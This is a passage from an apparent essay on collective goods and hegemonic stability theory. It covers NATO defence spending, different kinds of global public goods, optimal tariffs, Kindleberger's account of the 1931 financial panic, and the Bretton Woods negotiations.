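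The timing suggests that the allies raised defence spending mainly in response to Russia. CSIS calculates that the European members and Canada increased their spending by 33 per cent in real terms from 2014 to 2022, and by 54 per cent in the three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Donald Trump pressed them hard during his first term, but their spending rose by only about 4 to 6 per cent a year in real terms from 2017 to 2020, according to NATO's figures. It rose by nearly 19 per cent in 2024, before he returned to office.

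The geographic pattern of spending supports the same conclusion. The United States has pressed all its allies to spend more, but The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) found that the countries closest to Russia have responded far more strongly. The joint-product model would predict this, because a Lithuanian brigade protects Lithuania first. An April 2026 update to the Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025) reports that Norway, which borders Russia, has overtaken the United States in defence spending per head.

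Pressure explains more of what the distant allies did. Between 2024 and 2025, estimated spending rose from 1.29 to 2.00 per cent of GDP in Belgium, from 1.43 to 2.00 in Spain, from 1.58 to 2.00 in Portugal and from 1.47 to 2.01 in Canada. These countries' distance from Russia had not changed, and a government responding only to danger would be unlikely to meet an agreed target so exactly. The broadcaster DW counted ten members that reported between 2.00 and 2.05 per cent for 2025.

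Some of those reported figures were too high. In July 2026, revised figures put the Czech Republic at 1.86 per cent for 2025, Slovenia at 1.57 and Albania at 1.48, although NATO had earlier announced that every member had reached 2 per cent. A target gives a reluctant government a reason to count more of its existing spending as defence, as well as to spend more.

In Reuben and Riedl's experiment, punishment did little to make free-riders contribute when most of the gain went to the favoured player. Portugal may similarly gain little from a larger army beyond American goodwill, whereas Lithuania would have reason to rearm even without American pressure.

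Pressure and threat can also reinforce each other. An ally that doubts whether the United States would defend it has less free protection to rely on, even if American spending stays the same, so its reaction curve implies that it will buy more of its own. Olson and Zeckhauser dismissed American threats to leave as hardly credible, because the United States would suffer if Europe fell to the Soviet Union. Such threats may now be easier to believe. In June 2026, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, criticised allies that had no credible plan to meet the new target and announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe.

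If allies believe that the United States might protect only those who pay, its protection becomes more like a club good, and free-riding becomes riskier. But a country that pays for its own defence also has less need of the alliance. Blankenship (2024) argues that Western European allies may be better able to defend themselves than American allies in Asia, so getting Europeans to pay more carries a greater risk of breaking up the alliance.

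## Which collective goods can one member supply alone?

In the earlier examples, contributions add up, so a unit of defence from Little Atlantis protects the alliance as well as a unit from Big Atlantis. Contributions to many other goods combine differently. A dyke around an island protects its people only as well as its lowest stretch does, and once one laboratory has found a vaccine, the efforts of the others matter much less. Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, list four properties that affect whether countries will supply a global good, including how efforts combine and whether the supplier can exclude those who do not contribute. These two properties largely determine how much a dominant member can do alone.

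### Adding up the efforts

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for how individual efforts determine the supply of a collective good. Supply equals the largest single effort for a best-shot good, the total of all efforts for a summation good, and the smallest effort for a weakest-link good. The table applies these rules to three countries that make efforts of 6, 2 and 1, and shows the effect of doubling the largest effort to 12. The examples come from *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a Resources commentary on the 2007 climate conference in Bali.

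| Type of good | Example | Supply from efforts of 6, 2 and 1 | Supply from efforts of 12, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | Deflecting an asteroid | 6 | 12 |
| Summation | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 9 | 15 |
| Weakest-link | Eradicating a disease | 1 | 1 |

The leader's extra 6 units double the supply of the best-shot good and add two-thirds to the summation good, but leave the weakest-link good unchanged. If the smaller countries respond by contributing nothing, the summation good reaches only 12. The best-shot good is unaffected because their efforts were redundant, and the weakest-link good falls to zero.

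### Asteroids and vaccines

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and do $100 trillion of damage, and deflecting it would cost $20 billion. By Olson's test, any country that would suffer more than one five-thousandth of the damage gains by paying for the whole mission. Resources concludes that only technical feasibility limits the supply of this good, and that a single country would have reason to act without international cooperation.

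According to Hirshleifer, undersupply tends to be worse for best-shot goods than for summation goods, even though one member can supply a best-shot good alone. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in the laboratory and found, as expected, the most free-riding on best-shot goods and the least on weakest-link goods. As with the two fishermen, each member that could supply the good may hope that another will. Anomaly (2009), in a *Book Review* of the economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), expects political leaders to try to push the cost onto other capable countries. Members are less likely to wait for one another when failure would be terrible.

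The second-best effort is often worth something. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin developed different polio vaccines, and both proved useful. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call such cases "better-shot" goods and give a numerical example with two countries, in which each unit of effort costs 2. If one country supplies two units and the other supplies none, the supplier has a net gain of 3 and the free-rider has a net gain of 7. If the free-rider adds one unit, the supplier's net gain rises to 5 and the free-rider's stays at 7. The free-rider has no reason to help but loses nothing by helping, so a leader might persuade it to contribute with very little effort.

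### Cutting emissions

A large country can supply some of a summation good alone, but seldom enough. Resources reported that the United States and China were each responsible for no more than a quarter of the climate problem. China's share of emissions has since risen to about 30 per cent, but even if China stopped emitting, more than two-thirds of the world's emissions would continue. Some polluting industries would also move to countries without emission limits. If a country pays to cut its emissions by 100 million tonnes and foreign factories then emit an extra 20 million, global emissions fall by only 80 million tonnes.

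Leaders can get others to contribute more by tying the collective good to something the leaders can withhold. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, provided for trade sanctions against countries that stayed out or did not comply. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases set limits for only 38 wealthy countries and had no comparable penalty. Anomaly reports that Barrett credits the sanctions with much of Montreal's success, but adds that ozone-damaging chemicals, unlike fossil fuels, had cheap substitutes.

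Arce and Sandler are more sceptical of such treaties in general, arguing that governments tend to sign up to what they would have done anyway. The members of the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur pollution promised to cut emissions by 30 per cent from their 1980 level, but on average they had made two-thirds of that cut before anyone drafted the treaty. Arce and Sandler say the same of Montreal. If they are right, the sanctions mattered less than the cheap substitutes.

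### What it costs to raise the weakest effort

Free-riding on a weakest-link good is hard, because a country that does less than the others reduces the supply for itself as well as for them. Doing more than the others doesn't increase the supply. Countries therefore tend to match each other, which is why Hirshleifer found undersupply to be much milder for these goods. But they may all settle at a low level, or at zero, if none trusts the rest to do more.

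A leader can increase the supply only by raising the lowest efforts. In the example with efforts of 6, 2 and 1, suppose the leader spends its extra 6 units on the other two countries. The first unit raises the weakest country to 2, and the remaining 5 raise both countries to 4.5. The supply rises from 1 to 4.5, whereas spending the same money at home would have added nothing. Raising both countries to the leader's own level of 6 would take 9 units, 1.5 times what the leader spends on itself, and more if they cut their own spending once help arrived.

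Smallpox eradication shows that a collective good can be worth paying for alone and still be hard to arrange. When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensive campaign in 1967, the United States had no smallpox but was still vaccinating its population in case travellers brought the disease in. *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, reports an estimate that eradication would save the United States about $150 million a year, mostly by making vaccination unnecessary. The campaign cost $298 million, of which the countries that still had smallpox paid $200 million and international donors paid $98 million. The estimated US savings would have covered the donors' share in about eight months and the cost of the whole campaign in about two years.

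By Olson's test, the world was a privileged group. Yet Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, found that the campaign had trouble raising money and very nearly failed. The resolution that launched it passed by a very narrow margin and provided only $2.4 million a year. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* summarises Barrett's explanation that each rich country expected another to cover the cost and no strong lobby pressed governments to pay. The United States became the largest donor, according to the Center for Global Development, but its interest in eradication had not been enough to secure the money promptly. One donor can fund other countries' efforts on behalf of all, so the rich countries could wait for each other to pay, as they might with a best-shot good.

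India's experience suggests that both money and administration were obstacles. Its government decided in 1959 to tackle smallpox and stood to gain far more than it would spend, but its first attempt failed, largely for administrative reasons. Donors had to supply organisation and a workable strategy as well as vaccine.

A country may also refuse help. In 2004, local leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano claimed that the polio vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that caused sterility, and withdrew from a national vaccination day. By then the global campaign against polio had spent more than $3 billion over 16 years and involved some 20 million volunteers. Miller and colleagues report that polio then spread to nine countries that had been free of it. WHO eventually persuaded the leaders to rejoin, which rich countries could not have achieved by vaccinating more people at home.

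The last efforts can also be the most expensive. *The economics of malaria control and elimination* gives a 2016 estimate that finishing polio eradication would cost about $500 million a year. Doctors had diagnosed only 27 wild cases that year, so this came to $18 million for each case averted. Eradication could still be worth the price because vaccination might eventually stop, but the last country with the disease gets only a fraction of that worldwide benefit. Miller and colleagues point out that such a country may have no reason to finish even when every other country has. It then has a veto, like the firm that stays out of a cartel, and the leader may have to pay it well to cooperate.

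### Can a country be shut out of free trade?

The supplier of a club good can charge for access, so its own benefit from the good does not have to exceed the full cost. Sandler's 2023 slides for UN DESA, the UN's economic department, list the Suez Canal and air-traffic systems among the international club goods that user fees can finance.

Early versions of hegemonic stability theory treated free trade as a collective good, which a dominant state would supply for the same reason Bob buys the streetlight. John Conybeare objected in *Public Goods, Prisoners' Dilemmas and the International Political Economy* (1984) that free trade does not meet the definition of a collective good, and Snidal made a similar argument the following year. A government can charge a tariff on one country's steel and admit another's free of duty, so it can refuse access to its market country by country. Access may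 also not be equally useful to everyone who has it, since exporters often lose sales to each other.

Governments have used this power heavily. The political scientist Arthur Stein argued in 1984 that the trading systems formed under British and American leadership made trade freer but not free. They covered only part of the world and permitted discrimination, often against the leading country itself, so in his view they did not provide a collective good.

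Rules can make trade more like a collective good. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a government that lowers a tariff for one country must lower it for all the others covered by the rule, so countries can free-ride by offering nothing in return. Under a preferential agreement, the members keep the lower tariff for themselves. Using a model, Chochua, Lake and Willman (2026) find in *Plurilateral Trade Agreements* that preferential agreements stop expanding once governments have reason either to exclude others or to free-ride. How open a market is therefore depends partly on rules that its government has accepted and can withdraw from.

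### How a tariff can pay

Conybeare also objected that a dominant country may not want free trade. A country that buys a large share of the world's exports can push down their price by imposing a tariff, because the tariff reduces how much it buys. The tariff that leaves the country best off is called its optimal tariff.

Suppose a large country grows no wheat and imports 80 million tonnes a year at $100 a tonne. It then imposes a $15-a-tonne tariff. Its buyers now pay $110 and cut their purchases to 60 million tonnes. Foreign farmers, left with unsold wheat, accept $95. The government collects the $15 difference on each tonne.

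The country's gain takes three steps to work out:

1. The government collects $15 on 60 million tonnes, or $900 million.
2. Its own buyers pay $10 more on each of those tonnes, which costs them $600 million. The other $300 million comes from foreign farmers, through the $5 fall in their price.
3. Buyers also go without 20 million tonnes that they used to import. That wheat was worth between $100 and $110 a tonne to them and used to cost $100, so they lose an average of $5 a tonne, or $100 million.

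The country gains $300 million from foreigners and loses $100 million from the reduced trade, so it is $200 million better off. Foreign farmers lose the $300 million and another $50 million on the wheat they no longer sell. The table extends the example to higher tariffs, with all gains and losses measured against free trade.

| Tariff per tonne | Imports (million tonnes) | Price to home buyers | Price to foreign farmers | Importing country | Foreign farmers | Both together |
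|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80 | $100 | $100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $15 | 60 | $110 | $95 | +$200m | −$350m | −$150m |
| $30 | 40 | $120 | $90 | 0 | −$600m | −$600m |
| $45 | 20 | $130 | $85 | −$600m | −$750m | −$1,350m |

The optimal tariff here is $15. At $30 the country loses as much in trade as it takes from the farmers, and above $30 it harms itself as well.

A small country, which buys too little wheat to affect the world price, gains nothing in this way because foreign farmers still get $100 and its own buyers pay the entire tariff. Its best tariff is zero whatever other countries do, so it needs no leader to make free trade worthwhile. Size has the opposite effect here from the one it had on Bob, since a larger share of world imports gives a country a reason to restrict trade at others' expense.

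The exporters can retaliate with tariffs. Between countries of similar strength, both usually end up worse off than under free trade, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, cites the economist Harry Johnson's result that a country with much more market power than its partner can come out ahead even after retaliation. The exporters could also offer to pay the large country to stay open. In the wheat example, any payment between $200 million and $350 million would leave both sides better off than the tariff does, though the leader would then be selling openness.

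### Gowa's reply

Gowa subtitled her article "An Epitaph for Hegemonic Stability Theory?", but she thought the critics had overstated their case. The wheat calculation covers only one year. Over a longer period, foreign farmers can find other customers or plant other crops, and then the tariff no longer lowers their price much. Gowa compared the hegemon to a dominant firm that keeps its price below the most profitable level to avoid attracting competitors. A large country may likewise forgo its optimal tariff to discourage others from building up market power of their own.

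American support for the European Economic Community, a bloc with considerable market power, seems to contradict this. Gowa suggested that the United States expected the Europeans to unite anyway and preferred to influence the terms. For instance, it could insist that American firms be free to invest inside the bloc and so avoid its tariffs.

The temptation to impose an optimal tariff may also be small. Gowa cites two estimates of what Britain lost in the nineteenth century by choosing free trade instead. Donald McCloskey put the loss at no more than 4 per cent of national income. Douglas Irwin put it at about 0.5 per cent in the very short run and much less later, and found that Britain gained overall if its example had led other countries to cut their tariffs. A government might accept a loss of that size for diplomatic reasons alone.

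A leader may also give up its tariff as insurance. In the model in *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025), a leading country may uphold trade rules because it expects to lose its lead and the rules would then restrain its successor.

Gowa replied that governments know too little about each other for the threat of exclusion to work smoothly. A government that has promised open trade can still protect its industries through subsidies or unnecessary safety standards, and its partners may not be sure whether it has broken the agreement. Each government's best policy still depends on what it expects the others to do. In her view, the assumption that free trade is a public good captures these difficulties, even if it is not strictly true. She thought the theory's most serious flaw was that it neglected the politics of trade between states with no government above them,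 where a rival can spend its gains from trade on weapons.

Conybeare and Snidal are more convincing than Gowa on whether countries can be excluded from an open market. A hegemon can close its market to a particular country, whereas the light from a streetlamp reaches everyone nearby. Gowa gives good reasons why a hegemon might keep its market open and why trade agreements are hard to enforce, but those reasons don't make exclusion impossible.

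### Market access, money and loans

Some parts of an open world economy fit Olson's model better than trade does. Market access is closest to a club good, because each government decides who may enter its market. One large country can supply a lot of market access alone by opening its own market, but it cannot open other countries' markets.

A stable currency is closer to a true collective good. A Brazilian firm can quote a price to a Korean one in dollars without asking the United States, and this does not make the dollar less useful to anyone else. A stable currency is roughly a best-shot good, since traders need one reliable currency and gain little from a second. When several governments share a currency, however, Arce and Sandler count budget discipline among them as a "weaker-link" good, for which the least careful members matter most. Anyone can quote a price in dollars, but large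 dollar payments usually pass through banks subject to American law, and the United States can cut off the people and governments it chooses.

Lending in a financial crisis is partly a private good and partly a collective one. A lender of last resort, which lends in a panic when no one else will, chooses who gets a loan and on what conditions. But if the loans stop the panic, banks and countries that never borrowed benefit too. *The Governance of International Finance* treats global financial stability as a public good on which governments have enormous incentives to free-ride.

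Crisis lending also favours a single large supplier, because a loan that is too small may achieve nothing. Suppose a panic will stop only if lenders offer $100 billion. Three governments that separately offer $60 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion will fail to stop it and may lose their money, so each has reason to hold back unless it is sure of the others. A government that can lend the full $100 billion can stop the panic without relying on other lenders.

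## Why did Kindleberger think the world economy needs a single leader?

In *The World in Depression* (1973), Charles Kindleberger argued that Britain had stabilised the world economy before the First World War but was too weak to do so by 1929. Eichengreen and DeLong explain in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* that the United States had the resources but did not yet realise that economic stability required it to take over this role. Kindleberger's central example was the financial panic of summer 1931, which spread from Vienna to Berlin while the governments that might have stopped it waited for one another to lend.

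Kindleberger thought the world economy needed one country to lead it, or "one stabilizer" in the phrase Webb and Krasner quote. Small and medium-sized countries are all tempted to free-ride, and two large ones may compete for the lead or block each other's plans. A panic also leaves little time to negotiate. In *The 1930s and the 1980s*, Kindleberger (1988) wrote that a lender of last resort may have to act within hours, and that the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty, took too long to decide.

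### What a leader has to do

In his 1973 book, Kindleberger gave the leader three jobs. One was to keep a relatively open market for "distress goods", which producers must sell in a slump at whatever price they can get. In 1929, exporters shipped coffee, copper, rubber and other commodities to New York, where brokers bought them with bank loans. By his account, the banks were so busy with the stock-market crash that they cut off this credit, and prices fell by 10 to 25 per cent.

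The United States then made its market harder to enter when President Herbert Hoover signed the Hawley-Smoot tariff in June 1930, over the protests of 1,028 economists. More than forty countries retaliated. Kindleberger did not blame the tariff for the crash. He noted that in Keynesian theory a tariff can raise spending at home, but that widespread retaliation reverses the effect. He thought the result, with prices already falling, was a disaster.

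A leader's second job was to provide long-term loans to other countries, preferably lending more when trade was falling. Sales of new foreign bonds in the United States fell to $80 million in the third quarter of 1929, after the stock-market boom drew money home. They rose to $430 million in the second quarter of 1930, but the recovery was fragile.

An invented example shows how an open market and steady lending support each other. Suppose a country earns $400 million a year from copper and borrows $20 million abroad. It spends $100 million on its foreign debts and $320 million on imports. If the price of copper falls by a quarter and the lending stops, the country has $300 million. After paying its debts, it can spend $200 million on imports, so its suppliers lose $120 million in sales and the slump spreads to them. A leader that lent the country $120 million that year would keep its imports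 at their old level.

The third job was to lend during a panic, when a borrower that could eventually repay everyone may still fail because all its creditors want their money at once.

According to MDWiki's *Charles P. Kindleberger*, the second edition (1986) added the jobs of keeping exchange rates relatively stable and coordinating countries' economic policies. In the early 1930s, countries on the gold standard promised to exchange their currencies for fixed amounts of gold. In *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, Kindleberger described how countries abandoned these promises one after another. When investors began to doubt a currency, its central bank raised interest rates to defend it. Businesses and banks failed until the central bank gave up, and investors then turned to the next currency.

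Central banks also competed for gold by raising their interest rates above each other's. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, points out that these increases largely cancelled out, so they raised borrowing costs everywhere without attracting much gold. France and the United States were the exceptions. France's share of the world's monetary gold rose from 13 to 28 per cent between 1928 and 1932, and by 1932 the two countries together held nearly 63 per cent.

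A dominant country may not be able to stop others from devaluing their currencies. In an example of Eichengreen's model with invented figures, a country that devalues takes 4 units of output from its partner because its goods become cheaper. Each devaluation also does 6 units of damage to the monetary system, and the two countries share this damage in proportion to their size.

- If they are equally large, the first to devalue gains 1. But its partner then does better to devalue too, losing 6 instead of 7. The first country would also end up losing 6, so it has no reason to start.
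- If one is four times as large as the other, the small one gains 2.8 by devaluing. The large one loses 8.8 if it does nothing and 9.6 if it retaliates, so it does nothing.

The large country would do better to pay the small one a little over 2.8 not to devalue. In this model, a dominant country loses less by paying others to stay in the system than by threatening them.

### From Vienna to Berlin

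By May 1931, the Creditanstalt, Austria's largest bank, had lost 140 million of its 165 million schillings in capital and reserves. Austrian law required a bank that had lost half its capital to close. According to extracts from Kindleberger's book in Credit Writedowns' *1931* (2009), the government put in 100 million schillings, the central bank 30 million and the House of Rothschild 22.5 million. This more than covered the loss, but the announcement of the rescue on 11 May alarmed depositors in Austria and abroad, who rushed to withdraw their money.

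The newly founded Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks owned jointly, arranged a credit of 100 million schillings, or about $14 million according to EBSCO's *Credit-Anstalt Bank of Austria Fails*. Austria had used it up by 5 June and asked for another. The BIS agreed on condition that the Austrian government also borrow 150 million schillings abroad for two to three years. France then demanded that Austria abandon its planned customs union with Germany, which the French feared would lead to political union. The Austrian government refused and fell. Gil Aguado (2001), in *The Creditanstalt Crisis of 1931*, found documents showing that France had worsened the run on the schilling to force Austria to comply.

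The Bank of England's *Minutes of a Private Meeting of the Directors* (1931) record that on 16 June the Bank agreed to advance the 150 million schillings (about £4.35 million) itself until Austria could sell bonds. Three directors with a direct or indirect interest as creditors of the Creditanstalt left the room before the discussion.

Germany needed far more. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Financial Aid for Germany* (1931) reported that an international credit of $100 million, granted in June, soon ran out. Hoover had proposed that governments suspend war debt and reparation payments for a year, but France held out until 6 July. Hans Luther, the president of Germany's central bank, then went to London and Paris to ask for a new loan. Newspapers disagreed about the amount. The Waikato Times' *German Finances* (1931) reported that he wanted £80 million, or about $390 million, and came away with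 nothing.

Time's *Beggar No Chooser* reported that Luther asked France for $300 million. France had plenty of gold, but it wanted Germany to give up the customs union and a second "pocket battleship", and to restrict credit at home. The Evening Post's *Near Breaking Point* (1931) described an American offer to join a £60 million loan if France took its share. It also reported that Germany could not accept the French terms.

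On 13 July the Danatbank, one of Germany's largest banks, collapsed. The government closed all the banks for two days and then restricted payments abroad. About a thousand German banks and businesses pledged 500 million marks ($119 million) to guarantee foreign loans. The foreign lenders renewed their $100 million credit, but Time reported that experts in London thought only an enormous loan would really help Germany.

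Britain and France were considering a joint loan that they and the United States would guarantee. In a telephone call on 15 July, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State*, Hoover said he could not take part without an act of Congress. With a budget deficit of $1.6 billion and high unemployment expected that winter, he thought it "preposterous" to suppose that Congress would agree.

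Luther had also asked George Harrison, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, to place another $100 million with New York banks. Harrison refused. The banks would consider a loan only if Germany repaid it before paying reparations, and if the central banks of Britain and France took part. But New York bankers agreed to keep $400 million of existing trade credit in Germany, provided British and French banks kept theirs.

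### Unable or unwilling?

The memorandum largely supports Kindleberger's claim that the United States was unwilling to lead, although Hoover offered to give up a year of war-debt payments. It also shows that the country had a lot to lose. By Hoover's figures, Americans had $800 million in short-term loans to Germany when the trouble began, while the French and the British had $200 million each. Lending another $100 million would have been worthwhile if it saved more than an eighth of the American loans, even if Germany never repaid the new money. A $300 million loan would have had to save more than three-eighths.

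Nobody could be sure that either sum would be enough. The gains would also have gone mainly to banks, while taxpayers would have carried the risk of a government loan. Olson's test treats a country as a single member of the group, so a country can pass it even when the people who would have to approve the spending have little to gain.

The claim that Britain was unable to lead is harder to judge. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to central Europe. Harrison believed its governor, Montagu Norman, could afford to lend more and was trying to pass the problem to someone else. If Harrison was right, Britain and the United States were playing the fishermen's game of chicken, in which each would rather the other paid.

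France complicates an account centered on Britain and the United States. It had money to lend and was willing to lend it in exchange for political concessions. Kindleberger later wrote that neither France nor the United States had yet recognized its international responsibilities.

The BIS could not fill the gap. *Anxiety within Germany at climax*, a chapter in a history of the crisis, describes it as having neither the resources nor the inclination to intervene. Governments were partly responsible. Flores Zendejas and Nodari found that some stopped their central banks from supporting the BIS's attempts to raise more money.

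### Leadership and power

Kindleberger preferred the word "leadership" to "hegemony", and French policy in 1931 illustrates why. In a 1981 article, *Dominance and Leadership in the International Economy*, he called a country dominant if others had to take it into account but it could ignore them. A leader persuades others to follow a course that may not suit their short-term interests, and accepts extra costs. In 1931 France used its gold to make Austria and Germany change their foreign policies, whereas Kindleberger wanted a country that would lend to stop the panic. He worried more about a shortage of leaders than an excess of power.

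Kindleberger was open to alternatives to American leadership. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Meet the Man Who Helped Make the Dollar the World's Currency*, his biographer Perry Mehrling explains that Kindleberger saw the dollar system as a public good. He considered giving Europeans a voice on the committee that sets American monetary policy, or making the Bank for International Settlements the world's central bank. In his 1973 book, he called international institutions with real authority the most attractive solution, though perhaps the least likely.

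Meardon (2014), in *On Kindleberger and hegemony*, traces the idea to Kindleberger's work for the US government. Kindleberger ran the State Department's division for German and Austrian economic affairs from 1945 to 1947, then advised on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. In both jobs he observed, and indirectly took part in, preparations for West Germany's 1948 currency reform. In the 1990s he wrote an essay about the reform with F. Taylor Ostrander, a friend who had also worked on it. Meardon interprets the essay as an attempt to reclaim the theory from the scholars who had developed it after him.

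The German reform is an awkward model for leadership by persuasion, however, because the United States and its allies occupied the country and could introduce a new currency without the Germans' consent. The reform shows what a single authority can achieve, but a leader among independent states has no such authority.

Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner accepted the argument about collective goods but gave the dominant state a more selfish motive. Gilpin argued that it builds an open economy because openness serves its security and political interests as well as its prosperity. In Krasner's version, openness raises the dominant state's income and gives it leverage, because a break in trade would hurt its smaller partners more. Other states may also benefit from the openness.

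The two versions imply different risks. A leader of Kindleberger's kind may tire of paying for everyone else, while one of Gilpin's or Krasner's kind may close its market once openness stops serving its interests. The power-based version explains French lending in 1931 better. It explains the American tariff of 1930 less well, since the United States was already the largest economy and should, by Krasner's logic, have wanted open trade. Krasner conceded that the interwar years did not fit and suggested that domestic interests and institutions had been slow to adapt to the country's new position. A criticism published on the academic website E-International Relations is that neither version accounts for how domestic preferences shape a country's foreign economic policy. Hoover's fear of Congress is a good example of this domestic influence.

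### Was the gold standard to blame?

Eichengreen's *Golden Fetters* (1992) gives a rival explanation, in which the gold standard spread the slump from the United States to the rest of the world and made it worse. Central banks usually had to hold gold against the money they issued. When gold flowed out, they had to raise interest rates even if their economies were already shrinking. They could not lend freely to failing banks either, because people might exchange the new money for gold. Countries began to recover only after they left the gold standard.

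This explains how the slump reached so many countries and why recovery had to wait. But the gold standard had existed before 1914 without doing such damage. *Golden Fetters* attributes the difference to the breakdown, during and after the First World War, of the cooperation and credibility that had supported it. Kindleberger would have said that the system had lost its leader. The two accounts overlap here, because a leader could have lent abroad to ease the gold shortage in other countries while France and the United States were accumulating gold.

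Eichengreen doubts that Britain acted as the lender in crises even at the height of its power. He cites Kindleberger's own observation that in the financial crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907, the Bank of England would have been the borrower of last resort, not the lender. If Paris was the lender instead, the period's stability did not depend on a single financial centre.

More American lending might not have stopped the crisis of 1931 either. When the panic reached London that summer, Britain borrowed $650 million in New York and Paris but still had to leave the gold standard in September, and about two dozen countries devalued after it. Lenders provided roughly $1 billion in short-term loans to countries under pressure, about a tenth of all short-term international debt. Eichengreen thought a larger loan might have saved the pound if investors had lost confidence only temporarily, but it would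 have had to be extremely large even by the standards of British or American hegemony. If the economy had deeper problems, more lending would only have delayed the collapse.

The case for a rescue is weaker still if Germany's crisis began at home. Ferguson and Temin's *Made in Germany* argues that it was mainly a currency crisis and a failure of political will, and that the banks were not the main problem. Hoover had heard that Germans had been moving their money out of the country for eight or nine months. Gil Aguado found that German creditors held only a negligible part of the Creditanstalt's foreign debt, so its collapse can have done little direct damage to German banks. It probably did frighten their depositors, but rescuing the Creditanstalt might not have prevented the German crisis.

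Other critics rejected Kindleberger's view that financial markets are prone to panic. They argued that markets are stable when governments leave them alone, and that the promise of a rescue encourages lenders to take bigger risks. In *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, Eichengreen (1996) defends Kindleberger on this point but doubts that a lack of American leadership caused the Depression.

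His defence is that sensible investors can cause a panic. Suppose a government owes $20 billion in foreign currency and has reserves of $8 billion. It can pay its debts as long as most investors will wait. If they all want their money at once, it can pay only 40 per cent of what it owes, so each has good reason to withdraw before the others. Investors may also copy one another. Someone with favourable private information about the government's finances may still sell after seeing eighteen others do so, because the others seem to know something worse. Later investors may then follow, although the nineteenth sale revealed nothing new.

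A lender with enough money can stop this kind of panic by removing the reason to get out first. Eichengreen accepts that rescues may encourage recklessness, but denies that efficient markets make rescues unnecessary. His argument supports Kindleberger's case for a lender of last resort, but the lender need not be a single country. Several countries could act together if they agreed quickly enough. New York and Paris did so when they lent to Britain, but France, Britain and the United States failed to do so for Germany.

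## What did the United States supply after 1945, and on what terms?

After the Second World War, the United States took on the leadership that Kindleberger thought had been missing. Between the mid-1940s and 1971, it lent and gave billions of dollars to other countries, opened its market to many of their exports and promised to sell gold to their governments at $35 an ounce. It had large resources to draw on. Webb and Krasner calculate that in 1950 it held 50 per cent of the monetary reserves (the gold and foreign currency that governments use to settle foreign debts) outside the Soviet bloc, while Britain, the next largest holder, had 7 per cent. In 1953 the American economy produced nearly eight times as much as the British one.

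The American lead in trade was much smaller. Webb and Krasner put the United States' share of world trade at 33 per cent in 1948, but they seem to have added its shares of world exports and imports together. Their 1986 figures, 27.9 per cent of trade and only 10.3 per cent of exports, would otherwise mean that the country bought about 45 per cent of the world's imports. Halving the 1948 figures gives the United States about 17 per cent of world trade and Britain about 12 per cent.

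In 1952, exports and imports together equalled 10 per cent of output in the United States and 51 per cent in Britain. A country that trades so little gains less from open trade than its size suggests, so it has less reason to pay for it. The United States could clearly afford to steady the world economy, but its reasons for wanting to are less obvious.

### A bargain at Bretton Woods

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to agree on monetary rules for the post-war world. They designed the IMF, along with the World Bank, which would finance reconstruction and development. Member countries would fix the value of their currencies, and the United States would tie the dollar to gold.

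The negotiators worked from two plans, one by the British economist John Maynard Keynes and one by Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury. British officials feared a return of the unemployment of the 1920s and 1930s. They also worried about the pounds that other countries, mostly in the British Empire, had accepted for wartime supplies and might want to exchange. Bordo, Monnet and Naef (2017), in *The Gold Pool (1961-1968) and the Fall of the Bretton Woods System*, put this debt at £3.7 billion. American officials were more concerned about trading blocs that shut out US exports, above all the one built around the pound.

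Keynes wanted a clearing union that would give each country an overdraft in a new international currency, bancor. If Britain bought $1 billion more from the United States than it sold there, it could pay from its overdraft without asking permission. The United States would receive a bancor balance to spend in other countries, and the union would charge it for holding a large balance. By Eichengreen's figures, if every other country had used its full overdraft, Americans would have shipped $23 billion of goods in exchange for bancor. White preferred a more bank-like institution with a limited fund and the right to refuse loans.

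| | Keynes's plan | White's plan | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total resources | $26 billion | $5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Most the United States might have to provide | $23 billion | $2 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Who decided on a loan | The borrower, up to its limit | The fund | Unclear until 1948, when the IMF claimed the right to set conditions |

The Americans got nearly everything they wanted on money. Their maximum obligation ended up less than 4 per cent of the way from White's figure to Keynes's.

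Britain did better on the rules. The United States first wanted the IMF to be able to veto any change in a country's exchange rate, and then proposed requiring approval from 80 per cent of members. Under the final text, a country could devalue without objection to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term nobody defined. White's plan would also have abolished exchange controls within six months of the war's end or of a country's joining, whichever came first. Britain won the right to keep capital controls, which protected it against a sudden flight from the pound.

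Keynes's proposal to put pressure on surplus countries survived only in the IMF's "scarce currencies" clause, which allowed members to restrict their purchases from the United States if the IMF ran short of dollars. American officials had drafted the clause with the immediate post-war years in mind, and the IMF never used it.

Eichengreen finds it curious, on a simple version of hegemonic stability theory, that Britain won so much when it was damaged by war and dependent on American goods and loans. He explains that the United States also needed an agreement and wanted it during the war, when enemy countries were absent and occupied allies could play only a limited part, so it had few other partners to play off against Britain. Careful preparation can also partly make up for a lack of economic power. Eichengreen notes a similar result at the 1922 Genoa conference, where a weakened Britain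 shaped plans for the inter-war gold standard while the United States stayed away.

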